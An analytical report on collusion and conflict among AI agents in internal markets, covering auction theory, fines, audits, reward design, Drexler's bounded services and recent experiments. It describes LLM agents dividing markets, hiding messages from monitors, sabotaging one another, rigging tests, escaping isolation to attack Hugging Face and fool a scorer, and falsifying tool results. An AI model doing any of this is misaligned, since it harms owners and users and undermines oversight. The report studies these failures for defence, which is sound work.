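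In *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997) and *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), Laffont and Martimort assumed that colluding agents also keep secrets from each other. Two writers forming a ring must decide which of them should win, and each has a reason to exaggerate its value to get a better deal. This makes it harder for them to collude, which helps the owner. In Laffont and Martimort's two-agent models, collusion does not hurt the owner if the agents' private information is unrelated. If it is related, the owner could check honest agents' reports against each other, but colluders can coordinate their reports, which leaves the owner with a worse result.

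Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that if agents don't mind risk, the owner can, in a wide range of cases, do as well as if they could not collude. The owner makes the group's total payment depend on the real outcome, so that shuffling reports and payments inside the group can't increase it. For example, an owner who values a right answer at 10 could pay the searcher and the writer a combined 10 for each right answer and charge them a combined fixed fee of 4 per question. Whatever the two agree in secret, they can earn more only by getting more answers right. The result assumes that agents decide whether to take part before they can collude.

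It also requires agents with enough funds to absorb losses, since a wrong answer costs the pair 4 and a run of them could bankrupt both. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies agents that work in sequence, share information hidden from the owner and have limited funds. Because they can't pay unlimited amounts, secret bargaining doesn't always lead them to the outcome that is best for the group. How the owner divides the surplus among them therefore becomes one of the owner's main tools.

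Identical copies come close to the case that Green and Laffont studied. Two writers that run on the same model, with the same instructions and documents, can each infer what the work is worth to the other. In Laffont and Martimort's models, collusion is harder because the parties hide such information from each other, but here they can hide little, so the owner gets little help from that difficulty.

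### Fines, informers and audits

An owner who can't prevent collusion by design can still make it unprofitable, because the owner controls every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation loses this power once its agents deal with those of other organisations.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a simple condition for deterrence:

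pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a punishment, and S is the expected loss from it. If a ring brings a writer an extra 5 per auction and the owner catches it a fifth of the time, the writer must lose at least 25 when punished. If the writer's balance is less than 25, a suspension can add to the loss. A writer that normally earns 3 a round would lose another 15 if suspended for five rounds.

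*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) compares measures used against human cartels with their possible equivalents in software. As an example of sanctions, it describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms. A large enough penalty on prices above the market average reduced collusion almost to zero. Such a penalty could miss identical copies of a program, because if they all raise their prices together, none of them is above the average.

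Idowu and colleagues also warn that a developer can escape a sanction by slightly changing a program and releasing it as a new one. This is less of a problem for an internal owner, who controls the names, but punishing one agent does little if its copies carry on with the same instructions. The owner can record each agent's ancestry and sanction the whole family, which no court could do to a human cartel. The owner can also fine agents without proving intent, but if the fines are too broad, agents may stop cooperating in useful ways.

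Human authorities often rely on informers. They hope colluders will race to confess because only the first gets full immunity. In the European truck cartel, MAN revealed the agreement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other manufacturers €2.93 billion. A software system that rewards informers would need to check their reports, since an agent could falsely accuse a rival or take turns with a partner at colluding and collecting rewards.

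Simple learning programs may collude without representing their collusion in any form they could report. A rule proposed by Banerjee, and described by Idowu and colleagues, avoids the need for a report by treating a price cut as a confession. Suppose two searchers both charge 9, and one drops to 8. If the other retaliates by dropping to 5, the owner makes up part of the first searcher's lost income. This makes it safe to cut the price, so both have a reason to do it first. In theory, prices then fall to the competitive level and the owner never pays. But a program that learns only by trial and error would probably have to receive the payment a few times before it changed its behaviour.

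Offering immunity to the first colluder who reports can fail completely when the colluders are identical copies. Suppose two colluding writers each earn an extra 4 a round, and the owner fines every colluder 20 except the first to report. If the writers are copies that always make the same choice, they report together or not at all. If both report and the owner draws lots for the immunity, each loses 10 on average. If they anticipate this, they will stay silent. The owner could give both immunity, but then colluding would carry no risk.

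Audits benefit most from the move to software, because the owner can log every bid, message and change to an agent's memory. The owner can also replay an old auction with one writer replaced or a message channel closed, and see whether the bids change. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing at random as well as after a warning sign, since agents may learn to behave well only when they expect an audit. They also note that language models can hide messages in ordinary text, so the owner may not understand even a complete log.

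Close bids are weak evidence of collusion when the bidders are alike. *Bidder collusion* proves that in certain first-price auctions a successful ring must have several members submit bids close together, and suggests this pattern as a test, but honest copies of one model would also bid close together. Replaying the auction gives better evidence, because it shows whether a writer's bid depends on what its supposed partner does.

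### Newcomers, rotation and short memories

A newcomer can break a collusive agreement. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile phone market, where three companies had avoided offering low-cost brands until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012 and forced them to compete. Finding a newcomer is much easier in software, but a copy of an agent in the colluding ring is likely to behave as the ring does. In the market of Qi and colleagues, the system makes some newcomers by rewriting the richest agent's instructions, which would favour members of a successful ring.

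Under VCG, an additional bidder can lower the price. Suppose two processors are for sale. The planner values the pair at 10 and a single processor at nothing, while a searcher values one at 10. Whichever wins pays 10. If a writer that also values one processor at 10 joins the auction, the searcher and the writer win one each and pay nothing, even though everyone bid honestly.

Rotation can weaken a ring of bidders for the same reason it discourages judges from trading favours, and the owner can easily shuffle agents between tasks and hide their names. But two identical copies of an agent don't need to have met before to bid low against each other.

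Limits on memory work in a similar way, since an agent can't punish a price cut it doesn't remember. The owner could erase old bids from the agent's notes or show it only averages after a delay. Idowu and colleagues also suggest sealed bids, because open auctions let bidders signal to one another and immediately punish anyone who breaks ranks. But these limits also make it harder for agents to learn what work is worth. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiments, bids in first-price auctions rose to the competitive level only when the programs were told the lowest bid that would have won. Hiding prices may therefore help when language models plan to punish one another, but make things worse when simple programs are just learning badly.

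Blocking side payments is the measure most directly aimed at the coalitions in Green and Laffont's theorem. A program can refuse any transfer that isn't part of an auction, but agents can still hide a bribe in the auction price. A writer that owes a searcher 3 can pay 8 for documents worth 5, and the accounts will show an ordinary sale. Agents can also exchange favours, and the two overbidders in the processor auction needed no side payment.

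### Fines in a simulated duopoly

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether monitoring and fines could stop language models from dividing a market, which *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* had found them doing in the same kind of market. Two firms each decide how much to make of two products, and each product's price falls as its total output rises (economists call this Cournot competition). The firms can't talk to each other, but each sees the last 30 rounds and keeps notes. They collude when each makes mostly one product and leaves the other to its rival.

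The study scored each run from 0 to 4, based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the level expected if each firm made its best response to the other. It compared a market without rules, a market in which the instructions forbade collusion, and a market with enforcement. In the market with enforcement, a simple program without a language model checked for signs of market division. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit with a minimum of $200, and then a suspension. Each round, firms received a notice about their status and how to improve it.

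| Result over 90 runs each | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made no reliable difference. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement lowered the score in all six combinations of models. The system punished at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the threat alone rarely kept firms from starting to divide the market. Enforcement seems to have worked mainly by correcting them after they began.

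The size of the improvement is less certain than the scores suggest, because the monitoring program and the collusion score rely on the same two measures. A firm that learned to make some of each product could satisfy both while keeping total output low and prices high. Profits were 16 per cent lower than in the market without rules, but fines account for some of the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds and that a market of two firms is a narrow test.

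The experiment also casts doubt on the popular idea of preventing collusion between copies by using different models. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which having more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion between language models. In the Cournot market without rules, however, pairs of different models averaged about 3.2, and pairs of the same model about 3.0. Each model arrived at a similar division of the market through its own reasoning, so the firms did not have to be copies to collude.

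### Eighteen traders and a mediator

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares a wider range of rules in a barter market. Its 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods. An agent loses 1 for each unit it produces and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. It can cheat by accepting a trade and keeping the goods it receives without delivering its own. Ng and Shen instructed each agent to maximise its own total and told it that it had no obligation to cooperate. Over 200 rounds, they added 16 hostile agents programmed always to cheat.

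| Rule added to free communication | Total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out trades for both sides | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 1,352 |
| Automatic monitoring with warnings, fines and suspension | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 |
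| Paying 1 to inflict a loss of 3 on another agent | 685 |

The mediator charged nothing, and neither side could cheat once both had handed it the trade. Contracts also promised delivery, but agents often refused to sign them or let them expire, and they completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as they did with no added rule. Private punishment came last because, according to Ng and Shen, each agent preferred to let others bear the cost of punishing cheats.

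They also replaced the programmed cheats with language models instructed to do damage, and tested six versions of the instructions. Under the most effective version, the models sent 1,099 private messages and made 766 bait offers. Their messages mentioned real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check. Honest agents' gains fell by 13.3 per cent, but the market kept working.

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the ranking is uncertain. The first set of hostile instructions raised honest agents' gains by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that the agents given those instructions made trading easier by accident, but the increase could also be chance variation between runs. If so, chance could also explain the damage from the strongest attack and the mediator's 15 per cent lead over the next best rule.

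The study tests protection against cheating, which is almost the reverse of protection against collusion. An internal market that transfers work and payment together already does most of what the mediator does. A mediator that also carried out private deals would make collusion easier, because a writer and a judge could use it to guarantee both the favourable verdict and the kickback.

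## How to build the parts as subroutines, and how that fails

A writer and a judge will make a secret deal only if both have something to gain. An owner could build the system from subroutines, which have no payoff of their own, instead of policing such deals. Which parts count as subroutines isn't always obvious, because selection by wealth can make even an agent with a fixed bid self-interested.

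### Four questions to ask about a part

An owner can judge where a part falls between subroutine and trader by asking whether training or selection favours its own payoff, whether it keeps money or memory between jobs, whether it can refuse or bargain, and whether it can pay other parts.

| Part | Own payoff | Money or memory between jobs | Refusing or bargaining | Paying others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
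| Function call, such as a program that counts citations | No | No | No | No |
| Language model called as a tool | No | No, if every call starts afresh | Can refuse, but has nothing to bargain for | No |
| Team member trained on a shared reward | Only the team's | Often memory | Can hold back effort | No |
| Agent in Qi and colleagues' market | Yes, through selection | Money | No, its bid is fixed | Yes, automatically |
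| Bidding network in Gemp and colleagues' market | Yes, through training | Money | Yes, by bidding low | Yes |

The failures to expect depend on how each part is built. A worker can give its judge a kickback only if the worker can make payments and the judge has a payoff. A part needs memory to punish a rival for breaking a price agreement. A lone buyer can starve its supplier of income only if it can lower its bid.

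If the design doesn't show whether a part responds to payoffs, the owner can test it. For example, a judge could assess the same 100 drafts twice, with a note in the second run saying that approving them will save the judge from deletion. If it approves many more drafts in the second run, it is responding to a payoff, even if its designer calls it a subroutine.

### Specified jobs with checked results

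The simplest alternative to payment is a fixed specification. In the question-answering system, the searcher might have to return up to five passages, each with the address of its page. A short program opens each page and checks that it contains the passage. This catches an idle searcher and one that invents quotations, but not one that returns five genuine passages unrelated to the question.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments on the AI company's own models, supports this way of dividing work. It reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one calls another as a tool, with a well-defined request and response, but do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

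Assigning roles is not enough, though. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups formed their own teams, some received set roles, and some took orders from an agent appointed as chief executive. How the groups were organized had little effect, and all the games were bad. Agents running on two of the newer models avoided clashes mainly because each kept to its own files.

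The receiving part can't always be trusted to check its inputs either. In another experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the reports overlapped enough to expose it. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but the accuracy of the company's Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Using a separate program to compare the reports would be safer than relying on the agent to notice the lies.

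A fixed specification can also miss useful work that nobody thought to include. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and let them look for security flaws anywhere in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each told where to look, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's discoveries lay outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw.

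### One reward for the whole team

An owner who can't specify each job could train all the parts on one shared reward, the value of the final result. If this reward measures what the owner wants, anything that raises it also benefits the owner, so no group of parts can gain at the owner's expense.

A shared reward can also avoid the weak effort that Holmstrom found in teams that divide their output. A training reward is only a number, so the owner can credit every part with the full value of the team's output. The ten agents that each chose an effort of 0.1 when they split the output would then each choose 1.

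The parts can still learn to free-ride during training. If the writer can already answer most questions without help, a searcher that returns nothing gets almost the same reward as one that searches thoroughly. To learn that searching helps, the searcher has to distinguish its own effect on the reward from the effects of the other parts.

Suppose a careful search adds 0.5 to the result, while every other part randomly adds or subtracts 1. With one other part, the searcher would need to try careful and careless searches about 32 times each before the expected difference was twice its standard error. With 19 other parts, it would need about 608 tries of each. If careful searching carries even a small penalty of its own, the searcher may settle on doing nothing long before then.

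Parts that have a common goal may still not share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four had pointed to the wrong option, and the facts they needed to choose correctly were split among them. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups using other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Anthropic mentions no rival rewards that would explain the difference.

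If the shared reward is a poor proxy, no part has an incentive to reject a bad answer that scores well. Suppose the owner gives all three parts a reward of 10 for any answer with three citations. The checker then benefits from a padded draft as much as the writer does, so it will learn to approve it. The parts need no kickback because the owner already rewards both the writer and the checker for the same bad answer.

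### Rewarding each part for the difference it makes

The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a reward that separates one part's contribution from the rest. If G is the value of the team's result, part i receives:

D = G(all) − G(all without i)

The second term does not depend on what part i does, so when i changes its behaviour, D and G change by the same amount. This means i can't raise its reward without raising the team's result.

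Suppose two searchers can each fetch one document. Document X is worth 10 to the team and document Y is worth 6, but a second copy of either is worth nothing.

| Searcher A | Searcher B | Team result G | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| X | Y | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Y | Y | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When A and B both fetch X, the team would still have X without A, so A's reward is 10 − 10 = 0. B's reward is 0 for the same reason. If B switches to Y, the team's result rises from 10 to 16, and B's reward also rises by 6. A shared reward would have risen by the same amount, but D has the advantage of subtracting what the others contributed. In the example with 19 noisy colleagues, their random effects would cancel out, leaving only the searcher's own 0.5.

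Both searchers earn zero, so each has a reason to switch, but if both switch at once, they duplicate Y and still earn nothing. An owner who deletes every part with a reward of zero would remove both searchers and lose document X. The owner should remove one and then recalculate.

Difference rewards also can't always serve as wages. Suppose an answer worth 10 needs both a searcher and a writer. Removing either one would make the result worthless, so each gets a difference reward of 10, for a total of 20. The rewards cost nothing as training scores, but paying them in money would cost the owner twice what the answer is worth.

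Calculating D exactly for 20 parts means running the job 21 times, once with all the parts and once without each part. The owner could instead train a model to predict the results without each part, but its predictions would be another proxy. Any fault in G also carries over to D, so if G counts citations, the writer that adds the most unnecessary citations gets the highest D.

### Training the whole system at once

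Gradient descent, the usual method for training a neural network, also doesn't reward the parts separately. An algorithm works backwards from the final result, calculates how much a small change in each part's settings would improve that result, and adjusts all the settings accordingly.

The calculation looks much like a chain of prices. Suppose the first part of a system receives an input of 2 and multiplies it by 3, giving 6. The second part multiplies that by 0.5, giving 3, and the owner values each unit of the final output at 4. An extra unit from the first part would add 0.5 to the final output, so it is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. In general:

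value of one unit from a part = (extra output it allows the next part to produce) × (value of one unit of that output)

If the first part's multiplier rises from 3 to 3.1, its output rises by 0.2. At a price of 2, that increase is worth 0.4, which matches the rise in the final value from 12 to 12.4.

A firm that sold the first part's output at a price of 2 would adjust the multiplier in the same direction to increase its profit. In this sense, we can describe a trained network as a market whose prices are the gradients. Chang and colleagues compared this kind of training to a command economy, but the central training algorithm still has to calculate prices.

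The arithmetic does not require the parts to be self-interested. The comparison with profit-seeking firms holds only if every firm takes the price as given. A real buyer with no rivals could offer 0.1 for the first part's output instead of 2. The seller would then gain only 0.02 from an improvement worth 0.4 to the owner, and might not make it. Gradient descent uses the value of 2 because no part can negotiate it.

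The method requires that small changes to the settings cause small, calculable changes in the result, so it can't be applied directly across a web search or a choice between two documents. A gradient also gives only the value of a small change, while a bid can cover a whole job. Gradients, like market prices, pass on any error in the owner's valuation.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler, who had proposed software markets with Miller three decades earlier, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even very advanced AI could consist of services that perform bounded tasks. He calls this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). One service would develop new ones, so the system as a whole could keep gaining abilities without any single part improving itself or pursuing broad goals.

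His main example is machine translation. A translation system takes in one text and returns another. It may need to know about history, law and sport to translate well, but this knowledge doesn't give it aims beyond translating the text. It also doesn't need a formal definition of good translation, because the training examples and the measure of success define the task implicitly.

Drexler also rejects the assumption that a system of rational parts must behave like one rational agent. A part can meet the standard definition of rationality while doing very little. For example, a program that acts only once counts as rational because it can never make inconsistent choices. There is no standard way to combine the goals of different parts into one goal, and an owner can deliberately set a proposer against a critic. A fixed function also cannot negotiate with another part or adapt to suit it.

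According to Drexler, parts that might still want to collude can do so more easily when they are few and similar, can succeed without all of them joining in, make repeated decisions that all can see, and all know this about their situation. He recommends the opposite, a system of many diverse parts that each handle a single task, see only the information they need, and keep no memory of earlier tasks. He considers collusion fragile in such a system.

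Others were more willing to accept the approach than Drexler's confidence in it. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) calls the ideas important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions. Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, sees some merit in the ideas but thinks people should be much less certain about AI than Drexler's writing often suggests. According to a summary of Alexander's *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), services might be safer, but malicious people could still misuse them.

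Another objection is that someone who only wants more money may prefer an agent that can look for any way to earn it over a collection of services that must each be given a task. Drexler acknowledges that people may build such agents and that they would pose particularly difficult problems. He also warns that connected services could start to behave like agents without anyone intending it, since there is no sharp line between agents and other systems.

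### General models in narrow jobs

Drexler expected optimisation to remove abilities that a task doesn't need, because unused abilities take resources to maintain. An efficient translation program, for example, wouldn't be able to plan a vehicle's route. But in the language-model systems of 2026, the searcher, the writer and the checker may all run on the same general model. In that case each can plan and negotiate, even the searcher, which only has to find documents.

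An owner can still restrict what such a part sees and does. A checker that receives one claim and one passage, returns "yes" or "no" and then starts afresh has little opportunity to make a deal. But two identical checkers may make the same mistake, and limiting negotiation would not prevent that. In one of Anthropic's runs, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project.

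A part can also learn an aim that its designer did not specify. Suppose the best answers in training usually came from long documents. A searcher might learn to select documents by length instead of relevance, and nobody would notice until the system got questions best answered by short documents. Removing unneeded abilities would not solve this, because the searcher uses the same ability for both aims. A part can therefore work against the owner's purpose even if it has no wealth to protect and makes no bargains.

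### Conflict without payments

Some of Anthropic's experiments gave agents payoffs of their own. In these experiments, three to eight sellers with identical costs each tried to maximise profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they didn't, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. The explicit agreements are much stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices.

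Other experiments produced serious failures without any payments. In one, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Over four hours, they disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down competing programs and disguised malicious code as another copy's work.

Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though agents in its model class often locked the others out first. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled.

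In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the finished programs' performance and keep the best one. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The agents whose programs lost eventually abandoned their users' instructions. The agreement ended the damage, but it let the agents make a decision that belonged to their users, who had given them conflicting instructions.

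These agents came into conflict without competing for a balance. Each treated completing its instructions as a goal and had four hours and enough access to obstruct the others. A subroutine that translated one file and returned it could not have done this. The conflict is therefore stronger evidence against giving agents broad access and contradictory orders than against using bounded subroutines.

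Anthropic also saw agents overwhelm a shared resource. When they managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they checked for openings as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic doesn't mention any payment for winning a place in the queue. Each agent was trying to get its own work done, and they overloaded the system because they all used the same strategy.

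### Twelve hundred agents and one scorer

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began cooperating on a much larger scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

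Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They shared ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer was a proxy for success at the assigned task, and one way of fooling it could have worked for all of these agents.

METR describes no payments between the agents. Redwood Research, whose researcher worked on the investigation, published a version of the report that mentions a few explicit exchanges of favours, but these were a very small part of the messages. Agents usually shared information freely. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others, and the investigators did not notice agents free-riding on this work.

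The agents therefore cooperated against the owner's interests without a market, a kickback or a designed team reward. Each was working on its own tasks, but a trick that fooled the scorer was useful to all of them and easy to share. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer. Only 21 gave reasons such as helping their peers or returning favours. The investigators had little time to check these classifications, and they did not study how the willingness to help had developed in training.

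The table compares Anthropic's pricing game and the OpenAI incident on four of Drexler's conditions.

| Condition that makes collusion easier | Pricing game | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Yes, three to eight | No, about 1,200 |
| Success possible without everyone | No, one seller could undercut the rest | Yes, one agent could find a trick for all |
| Similar parties | Yes | Yes |
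| Repeated decisions that others can see | Yes | Yes, through the message board |

Having many agents did not protect OpenAI, although Drexler's first condition might suggest it would. Adding sellers makes a price agreement harder to maintain because any of them might defect, but adding agents makes it more likely that one will find a trick they can all use. The incident does not refute his whole argument, because the agents were similar, worked for long periods and could communicate, all of which he advises against. But OpenAI had intended to isolate them, so the case also shows how much a system of separate parts depends on its barriers working.

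Checking outputs also depends on reliable records. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records it examined had successfully falsified some tool results. The falsifications it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. An owner who checks subroutines through their logs therefore needs to keep those logs where the subroutines cannot alter them, much as Lenat put EURISKO's safeguards in code that its heuristics could not modify.

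## When trading agents are worth their risks

OpenAI's agents worked together against their owner without paying one another, so an owner who abolishes payments doesn't abolish collusion. But trade adds failures of its own, such as idle sellers, kickbacks and bidding rings. A market is worth these extra risks only if it finds better choices than the owner's best central controller would, and if

value of the better choices > cost of collecting bids + losses from gaming

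### What the parts know and the owner doesn't

Hayek's case for markets rests on knowledge that no central planner can collect. In *The Wisdom of the Market*, Boettke defends this view against the idea that AI could plan an economy. He argues that much of this knowledge is tacit, such as a shopkeeper's sense of what customers will buy, and that prices form only when people trade, so a planner can't gather them in advance. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) pairs Hayek's problem with one named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which is that agents acting on local knowledge may also pursue local savings, such as using less computing, at the expense of the whole system.

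An owner can copy a searcher and test the copy on a thousand customers overnight, which nobody can do with a shopkeeper. *MarketBench* responds to the objection that an operator can simply observe its models by arguing that even someone who knows a model's design can't fully predict which tasks it will solve. It adds that an agent combines a model with tools, settings and stored information, and may belong to another company.

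The point about prediction is weaker than it looks, because when an owner can't tell whether a writer will succeed, the writer may not be able to tell either. *MarketBench* acknowledges that bidding adds little when an agent's estimate is only a noisy version of what the owner already knows.

Its simple model of the benefit assumes that agents can predict exactly which tasks they can do. Suppose a right answer is worth 10. A cheap writer costs 1 and can answer 60 per cent of questions, a strong writer costs 4 and can answer 90 per cent, and the two succeed or fail independently. In the market, each writer bids only on questions it can answer, and the cheaper bidder gets the job.

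| Way of choosing a writer | Right answers | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap writer | 60% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Always the strong writer | 90% | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Both at once | 96% | 5.00 | 4.60 |
| Market with perfect self-knowledge | 96% | 2.04 | 7.56 |
| Cheap writer first, strong writer if the answer fails a test | 96% | 2.60 | 7.00 |

*MarketBench* proves that such a market does at least as well as always using one agent or running both at once. It doesn't compare the market with trying the cheap writer first, which needs no bids and captures most of the gain. Writers that could perfectly predict their own success would save only another 0.56 here, by skipping attempts that would fail. Trying the cheap writer first requires a reliable test of the answer, but so does the model's market, because it pays only for success.

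### Do models know their own chances?

*MarketBench* tested how well six language models could predict their own performance on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software with tests that show whether a repair works. Each model estimated its chance of fixing each fault in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. *MarketBench* then turned these estimates into bids in a simulated auction.

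| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Tokens predicted | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
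| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models' success rates were nearly the same, but their confidence varied widely. Only the two Claude models forecast better than someone who gave the average success rate for every task. All six underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. (The study gives the typical ratio of predicted to actual tokens as 0.02 in one place and 0.19 in another, and the figures above fit the second much better.)

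Part of the error may come from the question, which showed the models the fault and the commands that would test a repair. In the runs that produced the successes, the models could also use a shell, test their work and revise it. A prediction that didn't account for this help would reasonably have been pessimistic.

In the auction, agents sell their work, so a low bid wins. A model that fails pays a penalty of $2, and its break-even bid is:

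bid = [token cost + 2 × (1 − p)] / p

where p is its stated chance of success. It wins if the bid is below a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Leaving out token costs, a stated chance of 63.2 per cent gives a bid of $1.16, which can never win, while 92.9 per cent gives a bid of $0.15. GPT-5.2 won a few auctions because its confidence varied from task to task. It earned less than 1 cent per task, while Gemini, which solved the same share of the tasks, earned 30 cents. An owner who copied the richest agents would therefore have bred overconfidence.

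*MarketBench* then gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the actual 79.0 per cent, but average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. The models had a better idea of how often they succeed but did not know much more about which tasks they would fail. An owner can work out a model's average success rate from the logs, so its bids would be useful only if they reflected knowledge about the particular task. All six models date from 2025, and later ones may judge their own chances more accurately.

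### Bids against a central router

*MarketBench* also tested a working system on 50 of the tasks. The six models submitted bids, and if the chosen model failed, a different one made a second attempt. The operator paid all the running costs and used the bids only to choose which model worked, so *MarketBench* calls the system market-like rather than a real market. The system solved 29 tasks this way, compared with 24 when GPT-5.2 made both attempts.

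A further test suggests that the bids had little to do with the market's lead over GPT-5.2. It kept the six models but replaced the bidding with a router, a single language model that read the tasks and notes about the workers and assigned the jobs. The router solved 27 tasks. A rerun of the market solved only 23, largely because Gemini kept winning jobs that it then failed, and a market whose bidders had access to their own records solved 28. The two runs of the same market differ by six tasks, more than the gap between the router and any of the markets, so the test can't show whether routing or bidding is better. The results suggest that the lead over GPT-5.2 came mainly from giving a failed task to a different model, which a router can also do.

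The choice between bids and a router also mattered less than the tools. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work.

In Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a co-author of the study reports a smaller experiment with 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. A market of three models scored 7.2 out of 10 for $1.34. One strong model working alone got the same score for $1.69. An orchestrator that split up the work, had it criticised and then revised it scored 6.7 and cost $5.33. The market's advantage was largest in reasoning, where it scored 7.1 and the others about 5, partly because only the market found the right answer to one probability problem. It did badly in coding, where it never found a worker in four of its 15 runs.

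Strange Loop Canon concludes that markets outperform managers when independent retries are worth more than one coherent line of work. The evidence covers five tasks of each kind, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. It is also mostly an argument for retries, which a short program could order without asking agents for prices.

A central controller also improves when it has better information. In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025), a planner assigned tasks better when it was told what each worker could do, especially if some workers were weak. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) reports a planner that beat two simple market rules in every simulated economy tested, though the paper limits this claim to those economies and rules.

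None of this evidence covers agents whose costs the controller can't see. *Markets, not planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case with a chain of contractors. According to Gemp and colleagues, contractors compete to offer the lowest price for a task and can subcontract pieces of it through further auctions. One central model estimates what the work is worth, and the contractors estimate only their own costs. They don't have to judge their chances of success, but the token forecasts above suggest they may misjudge their costs too.

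These comparisons do not account for collusion. Each simulated auction in *MarketBench* had only one bidder, so bidders could not collude, and the study reports no test for collusion in the working system. Gemp and colleagues leave the question to future work. The measured benefits therefore come from markets with no known rigging, and an owner would have to subtract any losses that rigging caused from those benefits.

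### Benefits that nobody has measured yet

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make larger claims for markets. In the markets described so far, each agent buys the whole task, changes it and sells it on. They call this a deep market and propose a "wide" one, which divides the task into separate goods. A writing agent could buy two documents and ignore the rest while another agent worked on a different part of the question. Agents would need to price only what they use, and many could work at once, which Baum's machine did not allow. But a wide market needs prices at which all the goods sell at once. Finding those prices is often intractable, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume a procedure that can do it.

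One claimed benefit of markets, which orchestrators share, is that they can adjust their effort to each question. A market can use two agents on an easy question and twenty on a hard one, and an orchestrator can decide when to stop, whereas a neural network of fixed size takes the same number of steps on every input. On olympiad mathematics, the market of Gemp and colleagues beat an orchestrator by only about two points.

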